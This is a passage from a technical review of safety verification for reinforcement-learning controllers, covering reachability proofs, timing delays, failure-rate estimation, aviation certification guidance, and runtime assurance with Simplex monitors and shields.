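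The cruise-control proofs hold for unlimited time and cover about 96% of the states in which the car is closing on the one ahead but can still avoid a collision. When Kresse and colleagues also supplied the exact set of states from which a collision was unavoidable, the average time fell to 2 seconds. Repairing the policies for safety also raised their average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. For comparison, the researchers retrained ordinary networks for 200,000 steps using only a description of the unsafe states, and none was safe in every test run.

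The docking proofs had to cover more than 850 steps, until every reachable state had converged to the docking area. No entrant in a 2025 competition proved safety for the whole starting region of this benchmark, even over the required 40 steps. The policies in the docking proofs had a simpler form than the competition's ordinary neural network, which probably explains part of the improvement.

The obstacle-avoiding car had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs before its repair, but the proof failed at the third step. At the 95% confidence level, 1,000 safe runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about one in 330. The proof may therefore have failed because of a rare but real failure in the car's behavior, or only because of the over-approximation.

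All three tasks have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the main challenge for future work. The search also requires a lot of computation when the action that needs changing comes many steps before the accident.

### The property and the plant model

The cruise-control proof rules out a collision with the car ahead only if that car keeps a constant speed. It does not cover cases where that car brakes or another car cuts in. Covering those cases would require a model that includes them, and some of the current starting states might then be impossible to prove safe.

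*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists three open problems in verifying neural networks: handling scale, expressing a wider range of properties, and building correct and useful environment models for reinforcement learning. Properties are especially hard to state for camera images, because nobody can write down the set of all images that show a clear road.

A competition benchmark about an aircraft that taxis by camera avoids this problem by joining the controller to a second network that generates the images. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 queries about whether its output stayed close to a simpler linear model. Those answers apply only to images the second network can generate, and real cameras may produce others.

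The plant model may be a neural network too. In the Lyapunov benchmark, a small network trained to approximate the drone's motion replaces the equations of flight. Shen and Chou note that their guarantees apply to the learned model, and suggest adding measured limits on its errors to the reachable sets. The added limits widen the boxes, so a less accurate model makes a proof harder to obtain. If random disturbances have known probabilities, probabilistic model checking can instead calculate how likely a violation is.

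A model can also leave out faults in the hardware. A proof based on the InnoCube team's simulator, for instance, would not have covered the times when the satellite's reaction wheels did not respond to commands.

### Timing assumptions

Most closed-loop proofs treat time much as the turn-based MDP does. Li and colleagues write the next state as f(x, π(x)), so the action takes effect in the same state x that the policy observed. Shen and Chou, as well as Kresse and colleagues, model the machine's continuous motion between decisions, but they assume that each action is available immediately and stays constant for a fixed control period. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) also uses a fixed period, one second in its example. Its method requires both the controller and the machine to behave deterministically, which excludes random jitter.

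The lane-keeping example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the car has been 10 centimetres left of centre for two steps, and each command now arrives one step late. The car still moves back by 1.5 times the offset, but it uses the offset from the previous step. Positive numbers are to the left.

| Step | Offset with instant action | Offset with action one step late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cm | 10 cm |
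| 1 | −5 cm | −5 cm |
| 2 | 2.5 cm | −20 cm |
| 3 | −1.25 cm | −12.5 cm |
| 4 | 0.6 cm | 17.5 cm |
| 5 | −0.3 cm | 36.25 cm |

The Lyapunov proof was correct when the car's actions take effect instantly, but when they are delayed, the car swings more and more widely. Both columns use the same policy.

A verifier can account for a fixed delay by adding variables to the state (state augmentation). In this example, the state would contain both the current and the previous offset, and no Lyapunov proof of stability would be possible. The extra variables make verification harder, especially when the verifier has to split their ranges. With jitter, the delay can change at every step. If three delays are possible, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sequences over 100 steps, so a reachability tool would have to merge many of them into larger boxes, which loosens the bounds.

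Other proofs, including the iron-ball proof, assume that the controller reacts continuously. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) makes the same assumption and verifies two safety properties of the aircraft taxiing controller. It acknowledges that real systems run at neither a perfectly fixed nor a continuous rate, and leaves variable rates to future work.

A few methods allow for delay or irregular timing. *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (Montazeri and Siami, 2025) proves stability for any constant delay. Earlier methods had to re-solve a large optimisation problem whenever the delay changed. The new method also allows the coefficients in the plant's equations to vary within known ranges.

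In return, the plant has to be linear apart from its neural controller, and its state variables must never become negative if they start at 0 or above. Liquid levels in tanks can meet this condition, but a car's offset cannot, because the car may drift to either side. A guarantee for every possible delay is also impossible for a machine that needs prompt correction. An inverted pendulum, for example, falls before the first command arrives if the delay is long enough.

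*Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) gives conditions under which a neural controller remains stable when the sampling interval varies between a lower and an upper limit. This is closer to the timing jitter of a real computer, but someone still has to supply the upper limit.

The UPMSat-2 team calculated an upper limit on the computing time of its satellite policy. The lookup-table policies that ReachECO repairs can run directly as digital circuits, which should make their timing easy to bound. Current driving computers have no usable limit of this kind, so a stability proof for a car would have to assume a maximum delay that the computer may sometimes exceed.

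## Estimates of failure rates and what regulators ask for

A proof gives a yes-or-no answer that holds only for the conditions in its model. Engineers also need an estimate of the failure rate to judge whether failures are rare enough to accept. They can count failures in tests, calculate a failure probability from a model of the controller's behaviour, or combine local proofs with data on how often each condition occurs.

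### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials in a row succeed is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure probability were higher than the bound, more than 95% of such test series would contain at least one failure.

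To show that fewer than one trial in a billion fails, a tester needs about three billion trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion.

The same rule works for hours of operation. Three billion hours is about 342,000 years, so a fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night would take about 342 years to accumulate them. The published flights of InnoCube's learned controller add up to a little over an hour at most. Even if nothing in that time counts as a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about three an hour.

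Simulation is much faster. A thousand computers, each running at 1,000 times real speed, could simulate three billion hours in 125 days. But this would give the failure rate of the simulated machine, not the real one.

The rule also depends on what counts as a trial. A day of driving at 50 actions a second contains 4.3 million control steps, but they are not independent, because a car that is stable at one step will probably be stable at the next. If the route and weather don't change, the whole day may count as little more than one trial of those conditions. Strictly, the count also restarts whenever engineers change the policy, as they often did during the X-62A flights.

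The trials must also match the conditions of use. A search program such as STARLA picks the most dangerous episodes, so the share of its tests that end in failure does not estimate how often the controller will fail in service.

### A Markov chain of risk levels

Crashes may be too rare to count, but a model of how a robot moves between safe and dangerous situations can also use near misses, which are more common. Dong, Zhao and Huang at the University of Liverpool built such a model for a small wheeled robot that drives to a goal while avoiding obstacles (*Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, 2021).

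Their model is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Four of the five states are ranges of distance from the robot to the nearest obstacle, and the fifth is a crash. The robot is at negligible risk in the farthest range, three metres or more. To estimate the probability of moving from state i to state j, the researchers recorded many runs and divided the number of moves from i to j by the total number of moves from i. A second, simpler chain ends the mission with a fixed probability at each step, chosen to match the average mission length.

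A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates how likely each of five properties is to hold. The researchers wrote these properties in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as "the mission eventually ends without a crash".

| Property | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Safety | Probability that the mission ends without a crash |
| Robustness | Probability that the mission ends without a crash once the robot has entered the highest-risk state short of a crash |
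| Resilience | How little the robot strays into the riskier states during missions without a crash |
| Detection | How early in the mission the robot first enters the highest-risk state short of a crash |
| Recovery | How quickly it returns from there to negligible risk |

In a simpler chain, for example, a robot is far from obstacles, near one, or crashed. When it is far away, it has a 2% chance of being near an obstacle at the next step. When it is near one, it has a 40% chance of getting away and a 1% chance of crashing at each step. If missions last 100 steps on average, the model checker would calculate that 4.3% of them end in a crash. If noisier sensors raise the 2% to 4%, the crash rate becomes 8.0%.

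A small error in estimating the probability of a rare event can greatly change the estimated failure rate. Suppose the 1% came from five crashes in 500 steps near an obstacle. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 2.3%, so the share of missions that end in a crash could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 9%.

Dong and colleagues used 300 recorded runs for each chain and did not calculate confidence intervals. They chose 300 because the results hardly changed when they added more runs, up to 500. That stability is a weak test of whether 300 runs are enough to estimate the probability of rare events. If no run contains a crash, the chain gives crashes a probability of 0, but by the 3/n rule, 300 runs without a crash are still consistent with a crash rate of up to 1%.

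The team also tracked the properties over the first 300 episodes of training. At first the robot moved cautiously and never reached its goal, but its safety score was high. During training, a mission also ended if the robot was stuck for more than 1,000 steps, and the formula counts any ending without a crash as safe. Once the robot began to reach the goal, training kept safety and robustness high. It stabilised resilience and detection but did not improve them, which the researchers attribute to the reward including neither. Their abstract concludes more broadly that standard training cannot improve dependability properties.

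They then added more and more sensor noise. Safety and robustness fell, as expected, but the scores for resilience and detection rose. These rises don't mean that the robot coped better, because the detection score is higher when the robot gets into danger sooner, and the resilience score leaves out missions that ended in a crash, which were probably the worst ones. The researchers could not calculate recovery because existing model checkers did not support the formula.

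The states leave out a lot of information. A robot 1.5 metres from a wall is in the same state whether it is driving towards the wall or away from it, and whether its sensor data is fresh or half a second old. A designer could add speed or data age to the state, but each addition divides the same recordings among more states, which makes the estimates less certain.

### Bounding the probability for a whole region

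Recorded runs cover only some of the possible starting states. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) presents MOSAIC, a program that gives an upper bound on the failure probability for every state in a region. It needs the trained network, the equations of the machine's motion, and the probability of each fault. In the paper's tests, the fault was a "sticky" action, where the machine carried out the chosen action twice with a probability of 0.2. This resembles a command that stays on too long because the next one is late.

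For a single starting state, the calculation is easy. Each step has two possible outcomes, so seven steps produce at most 128 sequences, and the program can add up the probabilities of those that lead to failure. But a region contains infinitely many starting states, so MOSAIC works with boxes:

1. It divides each box of states into parts in which the network always chooses the same action, using branch-and-bound.
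2. It calculates where each part could go next, with and without the fault, and encloses each result in a new box.
3. It repeats this up to the time limit, and treats any box that contains a failure state as a failure.
4. A model checker calculates the highest possible failure probability for each starting box.
5. MOSAIC splits the starting boxes that have high bounds and calculates them again.

Suppose a pendulum starting at one edge of a box of starting states falls only if the first three actions all stick, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. From the opposite edge, it falls if the first two stick, which has a probability of 4%. Any upper bound on the probability of a fall for the whole box must then be at least 4%. If MOSAIC splits the box, it can give the safer part a smaller upper bound.

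The researchers tested MOSAIC on two learned controllers, one for a pendulum (two state variables) and one for a pole on a moving cart (four state variables). Each network had three layers of 64 neurons. For some starting regions, MOSAIC proved that the failure probability within the time limit was 0. The pendulum model grew to about 225,000 boxes and took roughly 50 minutes, while the cart model had about 75,000 boxes and took 30 minutes.

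Those results cover only seven time steps, or 0.14 seconds in the standard cart simulator, where a step lasts 20 milliseconds. An hour of operation contains 180,000 steps. MOSAIC also gives no lower bound, so a high upper bound may mean that the controller is dangerous or only that the boxes are too large.

The bound is also reliable only if the fault model is accurate. In the pendulum example, three sticky actions in a row have a probability of 0.8% because the faults are independent. If 20% of actions still stick, but each sticky action is followed by another 80% of the time, that probability rises to 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 12.8%, which is 16 times higher. Wikman and colleagues found that long WiFi delays come in clusters, so a model with independent delays could badly underestimate the danger.

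### Combining proofs with an operational profile

A third kind of estimate uses proofs for individual regions and weights each one by how often the machine starts there. Engineers call this set of frequencies an operational profile. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, divide the possible starting states into small regions and calculate:

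failure probability = G₁F₁ + G₂F₂ + … + GₘFₘ

Here Gᵢ is the share of missions that start in region i, and Fᵢ is the failure probability for that region. A reachability tool supplies Fᵢ by bounding the machine's path from the region, allowing for sensor noise. Fᵢ is 0 if the bounds never touch an unsafe state and 1 otherwise.

For example, suppose an underwater vehicle has to enter a dock, and the tool proves that it is safe from every starting position except those close to a wall.

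| Starting region | Proved safe? | Share of starts in the profile | Share of starts in actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the dock | Yes | 95% | 85% |
| At an angle to the dock | Yes | 4.9% | 10% |
| Close to a wall | No | 0.1% | 5% |
| Estimated failure probability | | 0.1% | 5% |

All the proofs remain correct, but the estimate is 50 times too low because the profile is wrong. This could happen if engineers recorded the profile in a calm test tank and the owner used the vehicle in a harbour with a current.

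The Liverpool researchers tested the method on a BlueROV2, a small underwater robot that had to dock in a water tank. They sampled 500 starting states to estimate the profile. Their method gave a more pessimistic result than testing individual starting points with the same profile, because it counts a region as failed if any path inside the bounds could be unsafe. The existing reachability tool POLAR produced bounds so wide that they covered both safe and unsafe areas, so the team had to tighten them first.

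Dong and colleagues report that the robot's reliability was not very high. They explain that its reward did not include safety, so it took the fastest straight route to the dock.

Engineers still need a great deal of data even with the proofs. If a kind of start never occurred in 500 recorded starts, it could still make up 3/500, or 0.6%, of future ones. To support a failure probability of one in a billion, engineers would have to prove nearly every region safe or show that the machine almost never starts in the unproved ones. Showing the latter from recordings alone would again require about three billion recorded starts.

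### Aviation's numerical targets

European and American guidance for large passenger aircraft sets an explicit limit on the probability of each type of failure, based on how severe its worst effect is. The last column of the table below shows the result of applying the 3/n rule to each limit.

| Worst effect of the failure | Maximum average probability per flight hour | Usual assurance level | Failure-free hours needed to show it by testing |
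|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 3 billion |
| Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 30 million |
| Major, such as a large increase in the crew's workload | 1 in 100,000 | C | 300,000 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 (a guide only) | D | 3,000 |

The targets can differ for other aircraft. The Air Current reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had postponed a policy on target levels of safety for winged electric air taxis to mid-2026.

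Regulators don't expect a manufacturer to measure a one-in-a-billion failure rate for software. Engineers calculate the probability of random hardware faults, but they control software errors through the assurance level, which determines how strictly they must write, review and test the code. For example, they have to trace each line of code to a requirement and show that the tests exercise the whole program.

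Neural networks don't fit this process well. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that nobody can trace an individual network parameter to a requirement. Code coverage tests also lose their value, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test can reach 100% coverage. The three work for the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which have an interest in a workable route to approval.

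### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing what it calls learning assurance to replace the missing evidence. In March 2024 it published Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI, with guidance for systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them under human oversight (Level 2). In the paper, EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represents those conditions, and test the trained model on separate data.

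EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, which is a numerical limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests covers every possible input. A bound is especially hard to obtain for a controller, because its actions determine which inputs it receives next.

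Issue 02 left learned controllers largely outside its scope. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the guidance concentrated on supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with correct answers, and only mentioned reinforcement learning. EASA also planned at first to exclude machine-learning components at assurance levels A and B. A controller whose failure could bring down a passenger aircraft would normally be at level A.

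EASA then began drafting formal rules based on Issue 02, a task set out in its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. The agency published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning for Levels 1 and 2, and leaves reinforcement learning for a later extension.

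That extension began with guidance rather than rules, when EASA published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. The proposal adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, or advanced automation. EASA (2026) says in its announcement that the person responsible for a Level 3 system may be at a remote location or not present at all. An AI agent like those on the X-62A, with a safety pilot on board, resembles Level 2 because the pilot can override it at any time, while an uncrewed aircraft that flies itself would be at Level 3.

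### What proposed Issue 03 would ask of a learned controller

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a 2026 essay on the opening chapters of the 239-page paper, describes bounded uncertainty as the paper's main principle. EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, so applicants must define where the system may operate and limit what can go wrong there.

An applicant would first describe in detail the operating conditions, called the operational design domain. For a learned flight controller, this could include the range of speeds, weights, winds and sensor errors, and a maximum age for the sensor data. The applicant would then have to show that the training scenarios represent those conditions correctly and completely, and that the controller works in situations that were not in its training. Since most learned controllers train in simulators, much of this evidence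 would concern how well the simulator matches the aircraft.

The amount of evidence required would depend on how much harm a failure could cause and how much authority the controller has. At Level 3, the applicant also has to replace continuous human supervision. The replacement could be a remote operator who steps in after an alert, or an independent automatic system that monitors the controller as a person would. A remote operator would handle a slow drift off course better than a sudden loss of control.

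Under the proposal, EASA could also lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system makes operations safer overall, though not for the most catastrophic failures. The applicant would need credible failure rates for both the new system and the one it replaces. EASA would also allow "shadow operations", in which the AI runs alongside normal operations to collect data. These data could improve an operational profile, but they would not include the effects of the controller's own commands, which never reach the aircraft.

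In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions that regulators could ask any applicant, including whether the tests cover abnormal and extreme conditions, whether the human role is realistic, and how the operator will detect falling performance after deployment. EASA adds that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

None of this is binding yet. Comments on proposed Issue 03 closed on 12 August 2026, and EASA still lists it as a proposal on its consultation page. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that comments on the 2025 rules had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second rule proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. A manufacturer can therefore use Issue 03 to prepare a learned controller for approval, but the rules for approving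 it are not finished.

### American practice and shared standards

The FAA works case by case instead of writing general guidance first. It agrees with each applicant on what evidence will show that a new system meets the existing rules, and records the agreement in an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues give the example of a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the network is at level D, a much easier case than a controller that moves the aircraft's control surfaces.

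The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in service. The first approvals will cover only learned AI. A deep reinforcement learning controller would meet that condition only if its policy were frozen before deployment.

European and American regulators are helping SAE International and EUROCAE develop a joint industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983. In 2025 the two organizations aimed to publish it in June 2026. The first edition covers only levels C and D, because the committee had not agreed on guidance for A and B. The FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model rather than on how the finished model performs. It wants applicants to measure properties such as expected error, confidence in each output and sensitivity to small changes in the input.

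*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) develops a structured safety argument for an AI system that lines an aircraft up with a runway and is meant to meet the highest design assurance level. The standard UL 4600 also requires a structured safety argument for autonomous road vehicles.

These approaches add requirements for data, training and the trained model, but the existing standards for airborne software still apply. The main one, DO-178C, calls for an analysis of worst-case execution time, like the one the UPMSat-2 team did for its satellite policy. EASA's guidance requires applicants to reassess a model if they change the computer that runs it, so they could not simply reuse results from a faster machine.

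### Runtime assurance

Another option is to make the aircraft's safety depend less on the policy. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks a complex function and switches control to a simpler, trusted backup before the aircraft leaves its safe limits. The policy can then have a lower assurance level than the monitor and the backup, which need the strictest evidence.

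This can greatly reduce testing. Suppose a policy needs rescuing once every 10,000 hours, and the monitor and backup together fail in one of every 100,000 rescues. If those failures are independent, an accident happens once every billion hours. By the 3/n rule, testers could support the two figures with 30,000 hours of operation without a rescue and 300,000 successful rescues, instead of three billion hours without an accident.

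The calculation fails if one fault can affect both parts. For example, if the policy and the backup run on the same computer, a single long delay could cause the emergency and prevent the backup from responding in time.

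## Tests of shields and backup controllers

Runtime assurance depends on intervening reliably and quickly when the policy would act unsafely. The two main kinds of protection are Simplex systems, which switch from the policy to a backup controller, and shields or safety filters, which leave the policy in charge but change individual actions that would be unsafe.

### The recovery region

The Simplex architecture has three parts: a fast but unproven controller, a simpler backup that engineers can analyse, and a monitor that selects which one controls the machine. The monitor only checks whether the machine is still in a state from which the backup could recover, so it does not have to judge whether the unproven controller's actions are good. Engineers call the set of such states the backup's region of attraction, or recovery region.

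Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a Furuta pendulum, the machine that El Asri and colleagues used to test slow planners. Its state x consists of two angles and their rates of change. The team described the recovery region of a classical backup controller with the condition

xᵀPx < 1

where P is a matrix that an optimisation program had chosen. The left side serves as an instability index. It is 0 when the pendulum stands upright and still, and 1 at the edge of the estimated region. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1, and the neural network gets control back only when the index has fallen below 0.1. This gap prevents the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

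The estimated region has to lie inside the true one, or the monitor may switch to the backup too late for it to recover. Nesti and colleagues checked this by simulating recoveries from points along the estimated edge while varying the pendulum model's parameters by 5%. The backup recovered every time, although they note that such sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

### Switching too late or too early

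The machine keeps moving between the monitor's last measurement and the moment the backup takes effect. Suppose again that a car is closing on the one ahead at 10 metres a second and needs 10 metres to brake. If the monitor checks every 0.2 seconds and its data is 0.3 seconds old, the gap can shrink by another 5 metres before the backup brakes. A monitor that switches at a measured gap of 10 metres may leave the backup only 5 metres, and the cars would collide at a relative speed of about 7 metres a second. Switching at 15 metres prevents the collision. Switching at 40 metres would too, but the policy would then hardly ever drive in dense traffic.

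In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance is lost by switching cautiously to a backup controller. They simulated a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path, because the pavement was about 2 metres wide. A deep reinforcement learning policy steered the robot, and the backup was a classical path follower limited to 0.5 metres a second. They estimated the recovery region from 1.19 million simulated runs of the backup. After each switch, the backup stayed in charge for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery time in the region they had chosen.

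The tests used a fully trained policy and one whose training was deliberately cut short. The table shows the results of 30 runs per controller on a track with sharp corners. The last row gives the results for a conventional controller, Regulated Pure Pursuit.

| Controller | Largest distance from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained policy alone | 1.38 m | 0.73 m/s |
| Fully trained policy with backup | 0.71 m | 0.49 m/s |
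| Under-trained policy alone | 2.75 m | 0.81 m/s |
| Under-trained policy with backup | 0.94 m | 0.50 m/s |
| Backup alone | 0.54 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Regulated Pure Pursuit | 0.73 m | 0.95 m/s |

The switch kept both policies within the limit, but on this track even the fully trained policy had no advantage over the backup. With the switch, it was no faster than the backup alone and strayed further from the path. The conventional controller was almost twice as fast and also stayed within the limit. On a gently curving track, the switch had almost no effect on the fully trained policy's speed, which averaged 0.54 metres a second with or without the backup.

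The largest deviation with the backup, 0.94 metres, was also well above the 0.68 metres the team expected from its simulations of the recovery region. Jäger and colleagues explain that the sharp corners created worse cases than the random paths in those simulations. The robot stayed within the limit because the expected deviation had left a margin below it.

### Fault injection on a real robot

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see whether the protection works. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) used it on a robot that acts every 50 milliseconds, again with a limit of 1 metre. They calculated the recovery regions with reachability analysis instead of sampling, and made a separate region for each range of path curvature. While the robot drives, the monitor predicts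 where the current command will take it and looks up whether a backup could recover from there, given the bends ahead.

To create the fault, the team reversed the steering of a classical controller that stood in for the unproven one. They varied how far ahead the monitor predicted. The table gives the largest distance from the path under each condition.

| Prediction | Simulation with the same equations as the proof | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | Real robot |
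|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | not tested | 0.89 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

In the first simulation, predicting one step ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs, as the theory implied. With the same setting, the real robot strayed more than 11 metres. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration, so the real robot was further off course by the time the backup took effect. Predicting 15 steps ahead kept the real robot within the limit, but that setting came from trial and error rather than the proof.

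The team had also given the system two backups, one that could recover from more states and one that drove faster. With a 10-step prediction, the real robot stayed within the limit when it used either backup alone, but exceeded it three times when it used both. Jäger and colleagues traced the violations to the system switching to the faster backup during a recovery.

With a 15-step prediction, the backup controllers took control of the real robot 70 times without a violation. If those takeovers were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 24 takeovers, with 95% confidence. The earlier aviation example of runtime assurance required 300,000 successful takeovers.

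The team then protected a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, without reinforcement learning. In three runs on an urban course, the backup took over once per run, not counting the start and finish, and the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres. These three takeovers show that the parts work together, but they give little evidence of how often the backup would fail.

### A separate processor for the backup

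Nesti and colleagues divided one computer into two isolated parts to keep a single delay from disabling both controllers. The neural network controlling the pendulum ran under Linux on three processor cores. The monitor and the backup controller ran on a fourth core under a real-time operating system, which runs tasks on a predictable schedule. A supervising program called a hypervisor kept a slow or hacked network from taking the backup's processor time or memory.

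Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checked the instability index and whether the network had delivered a new output. A late output could therefore trigger the backup even while the pendulum was upright. In a published example, someone pushed the pendulum, the index rose while the network was in control, and the backup brought the index back down.

The whole loop, including the network and the communication between the two parts, took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds in 10,000 samples. The control period was 4 milliseconds, so the slowest sample left only 0.02 milliseconds to spare. The monitor's own calculations took only a few microseconds. The network had just 128 hidden neurons and was trained by an evolutionary search rather than an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

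The same team's second machine was a rover controlled by a deep reinforcement learning policy. It drove along a laboratory corridor, guided by a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. As obstacles came closer, the backup capped the rover's speed at 1.5 metres a second, then at 1, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue.

Nesti and colleagues tested these limits in several ways:

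- They commanded the rover towards a wall at about 3 metres a second, its top speed, and it stopped without hitting the wall.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of the rover. The monitor ordered a stop within one control period of 100 milliseconds.
- They simulated an attack that doubled the policy's speed commands. The rover weaved from side to side, probably because the policy had never trained at that speed, but the limiter slowed it near the walls and it finished the course.

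The team does not report the number of runs or the failure rate for these tests. Stopping is a safe fallback in a corridor, but not always on a motorway. The team kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor only 2 metres wide.

The policy and the monitor ran on separate processor cores but used the same lidar data, so a late or faulty scan would affect both.

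### Safety filters

A safety filter changes an action by the smallest amount that keeps the machine safe. Many filters use a control barrier function, which applies the idea of a barrier certificate while the machine is running. The function h measures how far the present state is from danger. The filter might require that

h(next state) ≥ 0.8 × h(present state)

For example, h could be a car's distance from the edge of its lane. When the car is 50 centimetres from the edge, the filter allows the next action to bring it at most 10 centimetres closer. If the policy chooses an action that would bring it 15 centimetres closer, the filter reduces the steering to stay within that limit. At 10 centimetres from the edge, the limit is 2 centimetres.

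Stale data weakens this protection. If the car was 50 centimetres from the edge at the last measurement but is now only 35 centimetres away, the filter still allows a move of 10 centimetres, although the rule permits only 7.

The filter has to solve a small optimisation problem at every control step. Jäger and colleagues (2026) review what can go wrong. For some machines, nobody can guarantee how long the solver will take, and the protection may fail if the solver is late or finds no solution. Near the boundary, the filter may switch on and off rapidly, which wears out actuators. A valid barrier function is also hard to construct for a machine with complicated motion and limited actuators.

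Another design blends the commands of the policy and the backup, giving the backup more weight as danger approaches. This makes the motion smoother, but the two commands can cancel out. If the policy steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, the blended command may send the vehicle straight into it.

### Shields as a game

A shield permits any action that could not lead to a violation of a formal safety rule and replaces the rest. A program finds the permitted actions in advance by treating driving as a game between the controller and its environment. At each turn the environment moves, for example when another car accelerates, and then the controller chooses an action. The controller loses if the game reaches an unsafe state.

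The program first marks the unsafe states. It then marks every state in which some move by the environment would leave the controller no action that avoids the marked states, and repeats this step until it finds no more to mark. From any unmarked state, the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does within the rules. The shield permits the actions that keep the game in unmarked states.

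For example, suppose a robot and a person face each other in a long corridor. At each turn the person can come one cell closer, and then the robot can go forward, stay or back up by one cell. If the gap is three cells after the person's move, the shield lets the robot go forward, because that leaves two cells and the person can then reduce the gap only to one. If the gap is two cells, the shield blocks the forward move, because it would let the person reach the robot on the next turn.

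If observations arrive one step late, the person may already be a cell closer than the robot's data indicates. The shield then has to block the forward move at a gap of three cells, after allowing for the robot's own movement, or at five cells if the delay is three steps.

### Shields for delayed observations

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) extended shields to handle observation delays. The shield receives the last known state and the actions chosen since, the same information that state augmentation gives a policy. It permits an action only if the action is safe for every move the environment could have made since that state.

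A direct calculation grows exponentially with the delay. The program therefore first solves the game with no delay, then with one step of delay, then with two. A state that is unwinnable with a short delay is also unwinnable with a longer one, so the program can discard it before continuing.

When the shield blocks an action, it must choose a replacement. One method picks the action that leaves the machine furthest, on average, from any unsafe state. The other favours states that would stay safe under the longest possible delay. In experiments, both methods usually chose the same action, and the first needed less computation.

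The researchers tested the shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, with decisions every half second. In one test, two cars approached a junction without traffic lights. The game recorded each car's distance in steps of 2 metres and its speed in steps of 1 metre a second, which gave more than a million combinations. The researchers also gave the cars in the game stronger acceleration and weaker braking than the simulated cars had, so that rounding errors would tend to make the shield more cautious.

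With longer delays, the shield braked earlier and for longer. It often switched on and off during a single approach, because it guarded against the other car's worst possible behaviour, which usually did not happen. The researchers report no collisions in the situations they tried, but do not say how many they tried.

Calculating the junction shield took 13 seconds for a delay of one step (0.5 seconds), 48 seconds for two steps and 167 seconds for three. The calculation runs only once, before the car drives, but each extra step multiplied the time by about 3.5. At that rate, ten steps would take about 12 days. For a controller that acts 50 times a second, ten steps is a delay of only 0.2 seconds.

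In the second test, the shield had to slow the car near pedestrians who could move 1 metre in any direction every half second. The car never violated the safety rule, but the game occasionally reached a state with an empty strategy, where the shield had no permitted action to offer and the safety guarantee did not apply. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to rounding positions and speeds to a grid.

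Both tests used CARLA's standard driving program, which the researchers had made more reckless, rather than a deep reinforcement learning policy. The guarantee does not depend on how the driver works, so it would also hold for such a policy in the same game, but the number of interventions might differ. A policy trained without the shield could also reach unfamiliar states after the shield had overridden it several times.

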